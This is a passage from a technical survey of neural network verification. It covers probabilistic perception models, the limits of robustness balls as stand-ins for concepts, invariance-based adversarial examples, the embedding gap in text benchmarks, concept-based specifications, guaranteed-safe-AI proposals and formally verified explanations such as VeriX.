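For bright and dark scenarios, they found such a condition with ε = 0.306. This bounds the chance of an error at 52% over two scenarios and 84% over five, so the guarantee is sound but weak. For bright scenarios alone, ε = 0.01 works, and the chance of an error over ten scenarios is at most 9.6%.

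The same analysis of a simulated model race car, which reads its position from laser distance measurements, gave an error probability of at most 6.9% for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns. Watson and colleagues warn that their models are highly simplified and that readers should treat the error probabilities with caution. They also assume that an expert can list all the relevant conditions, and that within each condition the chance of a reading depends only on which range the aircraft is in. Gradually fading light does not fit these assumptions.

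### Conservative perception models

Dividing positions into ranges causes a problem even when conditions stay the same. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, studied a car that brakes when its network detects an obstacle. In one of their tests, the chance of detection fell smoothly from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres. A table with one entry for this range would contain the average, about 50%. With enough data, the confidence interval around 50% becomes so narrow that it excludes the true chances at both ends of the range.

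Their method corrects for both sources of error:

1. It divides the distances into bins and computes a confidence interval for the chance of detection in each bin. For 95% confidence in the whole model with 20 bins, each interval needs 99.75% confidence, so that the chances of error add up to at most 5%.
2. It fits a smooth curve to all the data and measures how much the curve rises or falls within each bin. It then widens the bin's interval by that amount on both sides.

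The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. PRISM computes the lowest and highest probability of a safe stop. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability lies between these two values. The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true chance of detection does. They found that the assumption largely held in their experiments and left a theoretical study of it to later work.

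They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with the object detector YOLO11. To build the table, they drove towards a parked car 500 times at 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 readings. To find the true collision rate, they ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed 330 times. The method's interval contained the true rate at every bin width they tried. An earlier method without confidence intervals never captured the true rate, and the new method without the widening step captured it only for narrow bins.

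"Conservative" here refers to the analysis, not to the car's driving, since the car crashed in two thirds of the runs. Wide bins also made the intervals very wide. The confidence level is also somewhat doubtful, because the interval formula assumes independent readings, and successive pictures from one approach to the same car look much alike.

### Markov chains extracted from networks

In these vehicle models, the Markov chain describes a physical system and the network is a table inside it. Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, instead learn a chain from the network itself. They check whether a network treats groups alike, for example whether

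|P(loan | group A) − P(loan | group B)| ≤ 0.1.

A simple chain for this property starts in one state, moves to a state for the applicant's group and then to a state for the decision. Sampling inputs and running the network on them gives the transition probabilities. Adding states for hidden neurons in between helps show where a difference between groups arises and which weights to change.

The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with a chosen confidence, the estimates are within a chosen error of the true values. Under a standard bound, estimating one probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 samples. If the estimated loan rates are 30% and 22%, and each is within one percentage point of the truth, the true difference is between 6 and 10 points and the property holds. The finding applies to the population the inputs came from. It also covers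 only group averages, so it does not show that any individual decision was fair or lawful.

Language models suit this approach better because they generate text by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. The text so far can serve as the state, and the network's own output gives the transition probabilities, so there is no need to estimate them from data. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, extract such chains from small GPT-2-type models.

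The full chain would be enormous, so their method follows only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5% and sends the rest to a single state called "low probability". It also cuts off very unlikely or very long texts. The true probability that the model produces an output with some property then satisfies

P(found in the chain) ≤ P(true) ≤ P(found in the chain) + P(cut off).

The first test used a model that plans how to manufacture a part, with only 7,840 possible part descriptions. When trained on 15% or more of the data, the model was 100% accurate on the test set if it always chose the most likely token. The chains show what can happen when it samples instead. Completed plans in the chain had an average probability of 0.907 with 15% of the data and 0.974 with 70%. The plans that the method cut off may also be valid, so the missing 9.3% is not a failure rate.

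Spieker and colleagues also checked the engineering rule that a plan must begin with one shaping operation, followed by any refinement steps and then any finishing steps. The model was proven to follow this rule with a probability of at least 0.9 for 57.6% of parts after training on 15% of the data, 97.1% after 30% and 100% after 50%. Test accuracy was 100% in all three cases, so it did not reveal this difference.

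The lower bound is much more useful for good outcomes than for bad ones. With 70% of the data, the chains contained no plan that broke the rule, but they left out 2.6% of the probability on average, and all of that could in principle belong to plans that break it. Spieker and colleagues also note that finding no violation in the chain does not prove that there is none.

Their second test shows how wide the bounds can be. A model with 87 million parameters wrote chemical formulas from 200 short beginnings, and a standard chemistry program checked whether each formula described a possible molecule. For 90 of the beginnings, the chain contained at least one valid molecule. In these chains, completed formulas had an average probability of 0.248 and valid ones 0.084, so about two thirds of the completed output was invalid. The method had cut off most of the probability, so the true average for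 valid molecules could be anywhere between 0.084 and about 0.84. For the other 110 beginnings, the chains contained no valid molecule, which does not show that the model would never write one.

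## Why a region of inputs is not a concept

A certificate's precondition must specify in advance which inputs it covers. Engineers could do this for ACAS Xu because its inputs have physical meaning, but a single pixel value has no comparable meaning.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car's camera network recognises pedestrians. "Pedestrian" is a concept, a category that people use when they give reasons. The postcondition is simply that "pedestrian" gets the highest score. The precondition would have to pick out all and only the images that show a pedestrian, using nothing but brightness values. Nobody can write such a formula, and if it existed, it would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

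Engineers start from a photograph that a person has labelled and prove a property of the perturbation ball around it. An object-detection benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe works this way. Its network, a reduced version of the detector YOLO, divides a picture of 52 × 52 pixels into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell. The object is determined only by the photograph at the centre of the ball, and the property holds if, for every picture in the ball, at least one box still reports that object with enough confidence.

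*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* uses the term "data manifold" for the inputs that a network will receive in operation. In most cases this set has no precise mathematical definition, so people usually approximate it with small regions around the training inputs.

### What a ball leaves out and what it lets in

A ball would be a good substitute for a concept if it contained all the images with the same meaning as the central one and no others. Handwritten digits from the MNIST collection show how far a ball can be from this. Each digit is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Moving a white stroke one pixel to the right turns some black pixels at its edge white. These pixels change by 1, so under the maximum norm the shifted digit is as far from the original as any image can be. A ball around the original needs a radius of at least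 1 to include the shifted digit, and a ball that large contains every possible image. A small rotation has much the same effect, which is why Singh and colleagues needed a separate method for rotations.

A ball can also contain images with a different meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show a photograph of a goldfinch and two altered copies. In one copy, a pineapple replaces the bird, and in the other, random noise too faint for a viewer to notice covers the whole picture. Both copies are at a Euclidean distance of 19 from the original, so every Euclidean ball centered on the original contains either both copies or neither.

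Changing the radius doesn't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with people's judgement at an image x if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label. If the measure is not aligned at x, some image with the same label is at least ε* away, where ε* is the distance from x to the nearest image with a different label. A ball around x with a radius below ε* leaves that image out, and a ball with a radius of ε* or more contains an image with a different label.

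A better measure of distance would help, but finding one that aligns with the classes is as hard as the original task. With such a measure, a simple program could label every image correctly by storing one labelled example per class and giving each new image the label of the closest example.

### Certified robustness to a change of meaning

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's decision without changing the meaning of the image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes the reverse case, an invariance-based adversarial example, in which the meaning changes but the decision stays the same. A certificate of local robustness proves that the decision is the same throughout a ball around an input. It therefore rules out ordinary adversarial examples within the ball, but it guarantees an invariance-based one if the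 meaning changes there.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the data for the closest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then changed the original towards that digit as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

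The researchers gave the altered digits to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4.

| Altered digits at radius 0.4 | People agree on a new label | Network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The network did about as well as random guessing among ten classes on the digits made by hand. On the program's digits, it still gave the original label 96% of the time. The two figures in each row add up to 100%, as expected if people change their answer and the network keeps its own. The certificate was therefore correct, but the network was wrong because it kept its original label, as certified, when the right label had changed.

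A network could produce this behaviour by, in effect, rounding every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and a change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6, so rounding would remove the change. But a person can easily see a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, and a few such strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. Ordinary test images contain no such strokes, so the test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

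A radius of 0.4 is unusually large. At 0.5, the balls around any two images overlap, because the average of the two images lies in both. The effect was also visible at 0.3, where the program changed people's answer for 21 of the 100 digits. On those 21 images, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained against attacks at that radius never did. The sample is small, and the ordinary network was also usually wrong, so robust training made an existing weakness worse. The researchers made these images on purpose, so the figures don't estimate how often such images occur by accident.

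Later work has reduced the conflict on MNIST without removing it. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) describes a convolutional network trained on both kinds of adversarial example.

| Training | Correct when the meaning stays the same | Correct when the meaning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
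| With attacks that keep the meaning | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| With both kinds at once | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds gave a compromise that was worse than the best result in each column. It also required ten people to label 500 altered digits. When Rauter and colleagues instead retrained the ordinary network with automatically assigned labels, its score on digits with a changed meaning fell from 80.0% to 25.9%. These results were measured against particular attacks, so they are not certificates.

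Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at the commonly used radius of 8/255. They trained networks of many sizes at that radius. The best withstood a standard set of attacks on 74% of the test images, and the trend across sizes suggested that robustness would level off near 90%. In a small study, people also agreed with the original label on only about 90% of attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the other 10% no longer fit their labels.

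If that estimate is right, a certified accuracy of 100% at 8/255 on these photographs would be undesirable, because a network could reach it only by keeping the original label on images that the label no longer fits. The certified networks described earlier reached only about 35% at this radius, far below the level at which this must happen. But an individual certificate can still cover such images, and the verifier has no way to detect them.

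### The embedding gap

Text has no pixels, so a program must first turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch that can result between the objects people care about and the numbers a verifier works with. The paper splits a proof about a whole program into three steps:

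1. The network has a property stated in numbers.
2. Any network with that property, combined with the code that turns objects into numbers and back, has a property stated in terms of the objects.
3. Any component with the second property makes the whole program behave as required.

Neural network verifiers carry out only step 1. The embedding gap makes step 2 difficult even for very simple data. Suppose a form has one question, and the program encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. A verifier could treat the two values as separate cases, but the number of cases grows quickly when a form has many questions. The usual shortcut is to verify the whole interval from 0 to 1, although a value such as 0.97 isn't an answer to anything. Consider the network

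f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.25

and the property that f(x) is never negative. For both real answers, f(x) is 0.25, so the property holds for every form that anyone can fill in. On the interval it fails, because f(0.5) is −0.25. The verifier's counterexample is valid in step 1 and has no meaning in step 2.

The specification language Vehicle addresses this gap by letting the user write the encoding as part of the property. Its compiler then produces the numerical queries for the verifier. This works if the encoding is a short formula, as it is for the form, but the encoding for sentences is usually a large neural network.

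The benchmark safeNLP, which Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and two colleagues proposed, shows what a verifier can prove about text. Its sentences come from two collections. One concerns chatbots that should admit to being machines when a user asks, which European law requires. The other concerns medical questions to which a chatbot might give harmful advice. The designers divided each collection into a positive and a negative class and built the properties as follows:

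1. They took a positive sentence and produced variants with the same meaning. Some variants change single characters or words, and a language model, Vicuna, rewrote whole sentences.
2. They used another language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn every variant into a vector, so that each became a point in a space with 30 dimensions.
3. They drew the smallest box around these points.
4. The verifier must show that a small classifier puts every point in the box in the positive class.

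The box fits the variants more closely than a ball of fixed radius would, because it is wide only in directions where the variants differ. But it also contains many other points, most of which need not correspond to any sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners, far more than the variants anyone would generate for one sentence.

In the sentence-classification benchmark from the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN refuted 61% of the properties and proved the rest. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, inside the box of inputs that the property covers, on which the classifier fails. Nobody has to find a sentence that produces those numbers, so the counterexamples do not show that the classifier misclassifies any sentence.

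The proofs have more value because they cover every sentence whose vector lies in the box, but their value depends on which sentences those are. The proof doesn't apply to a new paraphrase of "Are you a robot?" if its vector falls outside the box. If the vector for "Do you like robots?" falls inside, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mistake it for a question about the chatbot's identity. The verifier doesn't report how many unseen paraphrases or sentences with other meanings the box contains, so a developer would need to count both to judge the box.

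Casadio and his colleagues suggest using verified classifiers to filter the input to a larger language system. The certificate then covers the filter's decision on the vector, but not the larger system's output.

### Generated images and moving cameras

For images, researchers have tried to replace the ball with a set of changes that people can describe. One approach uses a generative model, a network that produces images from a few numbers. A benchmark by the developers of the verifier Marabou joins such a generator to a handwritten-digit classifier. The generator takes a digit and a short vector and returns a slanted version of the digit. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks the classifier's decision for every vector within a small ball. The precondition can therefore include slanted digits that no useful ball of pixels would contain.

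This approach can also give a camera network inputs with physical meaning. In a benchmark based on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, a generator produces a picture from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. A controller then uses the picture to compute how to steer. This lets an engineer write a precondition such as "at most one metre from the centre line". The method covers every value in the stated range, whereas the perception tables in the previous section gave only probabilities for a similar aircraft.

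The guarantee applies only to pictures that the generator produces. Extending it to the real camera would require showing that the generator can produce every picture the camera might take. This question doesn't arise for the digit benchmark, which defines its perturbation set as whatever the generator produces from the given digit and the allowed vectors.

In another benchmark in the competition, a generator produces a picture for a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. A proof shows that the two networks are consistent with each other, but both could be inaccurate about distances in real scenes.

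MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, uses measurements instead of a generator. It uses dense three-dimensional scans of rooms to compute what a camera would see as it moves forwards or turns. The networks must assign each view to one of 20 classes. The verification task covers tiny movements, such as 0.00001 metres forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees in either direction. If the camera's field of view is 60 degrees, that rotation shifts a picture 56 pixels wide by about 1/4,300 of a pixel. A proof would need 2,000 certificates of this size side by side to cover a full degree, and 500 to cover one centimetre of movement.

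The benchmark also converts the movement back into pixels before the verifier starts, by recording the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. The verifier then has to cover every combination of pixel values within these ranges. Most combinations match no camera position, so the verifier again checks a box larger than the concept.

MetaRoom uses scans of a room to connect numbers to meaning. Its designers call the scans realistic, and scans are easier to check than a generator because anyone can compare a computed view with a photograph from the same position. But a scan records the room at one time, so the certificate doesn't cover a different lamp or a person walking past.

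### A second network as the definition

A more ambitious idea is to let a neural network define the concept. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) proposed this in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, with the example that a self-driving car must stop at a stop sign. If g is a network that recognises stop signs and f is the network that controls the car, the property is

for every image x: if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "stop".

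The precondition now names the concept and covers all images instead of a ball around one photograph. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists NeSAL, the specification language for such properties, as having no implementation.

The proof takes g as given, so g's mistakes become mistakes in the specification. If g misses a sign that is half covered by snow, the image doesn't meet the precondition, and the car may drive on without violating the property. If g reports a stop sign in random noise, the verifier may return that noise as a counterexample, although no camera will record it. Errors that f and g share are the most dangerous, because they can make the proof succeed. Both networks may miss the same unusual signs if the developers trained them on the same photographs.

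Developers could try to certify g as well, but that proof would need a definition of "stop sign", which was the original problem. In practice, they can test g on labelled images instead. The overall proof then depends on a statistical estimate, much as it does with the perception tables.

### Con-spec

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, developed this idea furthest, with a specification language called Con-spec. Its basic statement compares the strength of two concepts in an image. For example, the property

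predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

states that whenever the network classifies an image as a truck, the concept "wheels" is stronger in that image than "ears". Mangal and colleagues regard such statements as formal explanations, because they are meant to show that the network says "truck" for the right reasons.

To measure the strength of a concept, they used CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP converts images and texts into vectors in the same space, and an image and a fitting caption get vectors that point in similar directions. The network they wanted to verify was ResNet18, an image classifier with an accuracy of 96.73% on their test data. Their method has four steps:

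1. They split ResNet18 into an encoder, which turns an image into a vector z of 512 numbers, and a head, which turns z into ten class scores with a single affine map.
2. They wrote several captions for each concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and averaged CLIP's vectors for them. The average gives the direction of the concept.
3. They ran both models on the same training images and fitted an affine map, Mz + d, that predicts CLIP's vector for an image from ResNet18's vector.
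4. They measured the strength of a concept by the cosine of the angle between the mapped vector and the concept's direction.

The last step looks nonlinear, but a comparison of two concepts is linear. Write r for Mz + d, and let w and e be the directions for "wheels" and "ears", scaled to length 1. Then

```
cosine of r and w  >  cosine of r and e
      (r·w)/|r|    >  (r·e)/|r|
      r·(w - e)    >  0
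```

The length of r cancels, and r is an affine function of z, so the condition is a linear inequality in z. The head is also affine, so a standard solver can search for a z that the head classifies as a truck and for which "ears" is at least as strong as "wheels". The solver took at most a few seconds per property because it did not have to analyse the encoder or CLIP.

The test data contain ten classes, and people had marked 18 attributes in the images. Mangal and colleagues treated an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. For each class, they paired every relevant attribute with every irrelevant one, which gave 522 comparisons in total, 72 of them for trucks.

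They then needed a precondition on z, because most vectors correspond to no meaningful image and a property for all z would fail for uninteresting reasons. They tried a box around the vectors of all images that the network assigns to a class, and a smaller box around the correctly classified ones. For trucks and cars, both boxes contained violations, though these were smaller in the smaller box. "Rectangular" was almost always stronger than "patterned" in trucks, but the solver found clear violations of "wheels" being stronger than "coloured eyes". Splitting each class into about ten smaller boxes reduced the violations further. Every property held in three of these boxes, but each contained only one valid input, so the proofs covered no more than a test of that input would have.

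Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible for large models but hold only in small regions, and they compare this with local robustness. They attribute many of the violations to meaningless vectors in the boxes, a problem the boxes in safeNLP also have.

They also state that the verification is sound only relative to the meaning that CLIP and the fitted map give each concept. They checked this meaning statistically, by measuring how often the expected comparisons held on test images. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except for comparisons involving "text". They recommend verifying only concepts that CLIP represents well.

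A high average rate still allows errors on individual images. The fitted map accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. In one example, ResNet18 classified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the plane correctly when it processed the image directly, but its classifier returned "ship" for the vector that the map produced from ResNet18's encoding. The concept measurement therefore repeated the error of the network being examined. Similarly, if ResNet18's encoder wrongly detects wheels, the head may output "truck" and the map may produce a high value for wheels, in which case the property holds even though the classification is wrong.

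Proving the property also doesn't explain why the network answers "truck". The head computes its scores from z and never uses the strength of "wheels". The proof shows only that the answer "truck" and a high strength for "wheels" always occur together in a region. This would also be true if the network relied on the road under the truck and roads always appeared with wheels.

### Proofs about the physical world

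Some researchers hope to prove much broader claims about AI systems and the world around them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. One proposed use is to check DNA sequences before a machine synthesises them. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) had already suggested DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably works only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

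The best argument for this plan is that it makes the assumptions explicit. Tests show how a system behaved in the situations the testers thought of, and a capable system or a determined attacker may find others. A proof covers every situation in the world model, so critics can focus on whether the model is right. The plan also allows for uncertainty, because a proof may establish that the risk stays below a stated bound without showing that harm is impossible.

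Sceptics reply that a proof can only be about symbols, and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world accurately enough. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance. Their proof ruled out certain faults in the program, but it did not show that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail. Despite enormous investment in self-driving cars, no manufacturer can prove that its cars won't crash.

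Verification is harder when the specification contains a concept such as "harmful". To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need a model of what the sequence does in a human body over years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes of the life of a single, very simple cell, which was a leading result at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. Even with a perfect model, a buyer would have to check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes.

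Defenders of the plan answer that they don't need to make the claim this objection disputes. A synthesiser that cannot produce certain pathogens requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof that the machine's software rejects everything on the list, not a simulation of the human body. A DNA sequence is a string of letters, so the precondition can be exact, and there is no embedding gap between the sequence and the numbers in the program.

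The disagreement is therefore largely about how much safety such narrow properties can provide. Existing methods of software verification could plausibly prove that a program enforces a list, and the sceptics' examples do not count against that. But the list is a substitute for the concept "dangerous", as a ball of inputs is for "pedestrian". It can omit a harmful sequence that nobody has studied or block a harmless one that resembles an entry. The proof does not show how well the list matches the danger, so biologists have to judge that.

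## Explanations that come with a proof

The inputs to some networks already have names. A lender's network may take an applicant's income, debt and postcode, which can be defined without a second network. If the lender refuses a loan, the applicant will want to know which of these facts led to the refusal. Researchers in formal explainability try to answer by finding a small set of inputs and proving that their values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are.

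Suppose the lender computes

score = 3·(high income) + 2·(low debt) + 2·(favoured postcode),

where each feature counts as 1 if the applicant has it and 0 otherwise, and approves the loan if the score is 4 or more. An applicant with low income, low debt and a disfavoured postcode scores 2, so the lender refuses.

### Certificates, attributions and sufficient reasons

A certificate of local robustness would show that every similar applicant would also be refused. If "similar" means differing in at most one feature, no such certificate exists here, because a favoured postcode would raise the score to 4. Even if one existed, it would not show which features mattered.

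A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the score. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a prominent method, integrated gradients. The analyst chooses a baseline input and averages the score's slope with respect to each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. A feature's attribution is its average slope multiplied by the change in that feature. In the loan example, the slopes are the weights 3, 2 and 2.

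| Feature | Baseline: applicant with every advantage | Baseline: applicant with none |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −3 | 0 |
| Debt | 0 | +2 |
| Postcode | −2 | 0 |

The first column adds up to −5 and the second to +2, in each case the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Both columns are correct, but the second gives no weight to income or postcode, although a change in either would have reversed the refusal. Other methods, such as LIME and Anchors, rely on sampling. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input, and Anchors looks for a rule under which the decision nearly always stays the same.

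A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Formally, a set S of features is sufficient for the decision at x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every allowed x′ that agrees with x on all features in S.

A set S of input features explains a prediction if fixing their values guarantees that the prediction stays the same. The explanation is minimal if removing any feature from S breaks the guarantee. The guarantee is a robustness property whose precondition fixes the features in S and lets the others vary. *Slice and Explain* (2026) lets the others take any value in their range, but researchers who work with images usually let them vary only within a distance ε. With that limit, the property is ordinary local robustness when S is empty.

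For the refused applicant, there are eight sets to check:

| Features held fixed | Highest score the others allow | Refusal guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | No |
| Low income | 4 | No |
| Low debt | 7 | No |
| Disfavoured postcode | 5 | No |
| Low income, low debt | 4 | No |
| Low debt, disfavoured postcode | 5 | No |
| Low income, disfavoured postcode | 2 | Yes |
| All three | 2 | Yes |

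The only minimal sufficient reason is "low income and disfavoured postcode". This explanation is provably correct, but it does not show whether the lender may use postcodes. The same proof would be valid if the third feature were the applicant's religion.

### Several reasons for one decision

A second applicant has low income, high debt and a disfavoured postcode, and scores 0. Any two of these facts guarantee the refusal, so there are three minimal sufficient reasons. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that, in general, a decision can have more than one such reason.

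The lender can therefore tell this applicant that the reason was "low income and high debt", which is true and provable but doesn't mention the postcode. The lender could equally report "low income and disfavoured postcode", but moving to a favoured postcode would only have raised the score to 2. So a feature can appear in a minimal reason even if changing it alone wouldn't change the decision, and a model can use a feature that the reported reason leaves out.

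A sufficient reason for a network's output may not reveal the network's bias. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) give the example of a network that diagnoses skin disease. A heuristic explanation might mention only the patient's lesions, even though patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses. They suggest that a formal explanation could expose the bias by including skin tone. It must include skin tone if every sufficient reason for the diagnosis contains it. If there are several sufficient reasons and at least one omits skin tone, the reported explanation may omit it too.

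### Finding a reason with a verifier

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed minimal reasons by removing one feature at a time. The method starts with all features fixed and tries to free each in turn. If the verifier proves that the decision can't change, the feature stays free. Otherwise the method fixes it again. For the first applicant, this takes three calls:

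```
Free income:    score can reach 5    fix income again
Free debt:      score stays at 2     debt stays free
Free postcode:  score can reach 4    fix postcode again
```

The method only has to try each feature once, because if freeing a feature allows a counterexample, that counterexample remains possible after the method frees others. But the order can affect the result. For the second applicant, trying the postcode first gives "low income and high debt", while trying debt first gives "low income and disfavoured postcode". Whoever chooses the order can therefore choose which of these true reasons the applicant hears.

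Each failed attempt also produces a counterfactual, an input that would have received a different decision. Here the first failed attempt shows that the applicant would have been approved with a high income.

According to Wu and colleagues, Ignatiev's group handled only very simple networks, such as one that tells two handwritten digits apart using a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. La Malfa and colleagues (2021) worked on text and limited how far the free features could vary, for example by allowing a word to be replaced only with its closest neighbours. They called the results optimal robust explanations, where "optimal" means that the explanation scores lowest on a chosen measure, such as the number of words.

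VeriX applies this idea to images, using the verifier Marabou for the checks. VeriX first tries to free the pixels that least affect the network's confidence, which tends to leave a smaller reason. If Marabou can't settle a check, the pixel stays fixed. The reason is still sufficient, but it may include unnecessary pixels.

### Sizes and run times

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on handwritten digits from MNIST and on photographs of German traffic signs. The free pixels could change by up to 5% for the digits and 0.5% for the signs. The table gives averages per image.

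| Method | Digits: pixels in the explanation | Digits: time | Signs: pixels in the explanation | Signs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 180.6 | 175 s | 357.0 | 854 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157 s | 383.5 | 814 s |
| VeriX with DeepPoly instead of Marabou | 330.8 | 106 s | 385.2 | 858 s |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13 s | 557.7 | 26 s |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9 s | 452.9 | 8 s |

VeriX's reasons for the digits cover 23% of the 784 pixels on average. DeepPoly, which doesn't split cases, was faster on the digits but nearly doubled the size of the reasons.

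Wu and colleagues also tested whether the explanations from Anchors are enough to determine the decision. They kept each explanation and replaced the rest of the picture with parts of other images, 1,000 times per image. The decision stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations. They list VeriX at 100%, but its guarantee covers only changes of up to 5% or 0.5%, much smaller than those in this test.

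*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) checked whether explanations from Anchors were sufficient. The share that passed was 25% for digits, 3% for CIFAR-10 photographs and 17% for traffic signs.

Larger networks are still difficult. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VeriX failed on most image tasks when the hidden layers had 200 neurons each, though it did well on medical data. The paper's method produces logical formulas that can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX's explanations, which makes them too large for anyone to read.

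### How hard it is to find the smallest reason

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is a verification query, so for ReLU networks it is as hard as the problems described earlier. Finding a minimal sufficient set takes one such check per feature, or 784 for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit.

A minimal reason need not be the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features where {x2, x3} is minimal but {x1} alone is also sufficient. To find the smallest reason, a program has to determine whether there is a set of at most k features for which no counterexample exists. Even checking one proposed set is a hard problem. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for neural networks, deciding whether such a set exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains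 NP and that most computer scientists believe is larger.

For a linear score with yes/no features, the question is easy to answer. The second applicant's score of 0 can rise by at most 3 without leading to approval. Freeing income could add 3 points, and freeing debt or postcode could add 2 each, so only one feature can be freed. In general, a program can free features one at a time, starting with those that could change the score least, and stop before the total possible change exceeds the limit.

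Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, also studied sets of features that determine the decision for every input. In the loan example, such a set must contain all three features. For example, when an applicant has high income and high debt, the postcode alone determines whether the score is 3 or 5. They proved that the minimal global set is unique and that, for neural networks, finding the smallest global set is easier than finding the smallest local one. For linear models, finding the smallest local set is easier.

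A feature belongs to the global set exactly when some pair of inputs that differ only in that feature get different decisions. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender ever uses postcodes should therefore ask for the global set, because the order of the checks can't cause the postcode to be left out. Finding this set requires a search over pairs of inputs, as verifying global robustness does.

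### Faster methods

In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that saves time by freeing many pixels with a single call. It tries to free half of the remaining pixels at once and divides them further only if the proof fails. In the best case, two calls free the whole image, but if every pixel belongs in the reason, the method needs more calls than checking pixels one at a time. They reported that VeriX+ took 90% less time on MNIST and that a better order of pixels made the reasons 38% smaller on traffic signs.

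Bassan and colleagues instead run the checks on a smaller network, which they build by merging neurons, as in the abstraction-based proofs described earlier. A reason that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. They illustrate this with a toy network that has three inputs and chooses class 2:

| Features held fixed | Network | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Proof? |
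|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
| 3 | Three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No |
| 3 | Two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

In the third row, the ranges overlap, so the small network can't show whether feature 3 is enough. The method then undoes part of the merging and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and, if necessary, continues until it has restored the full network.

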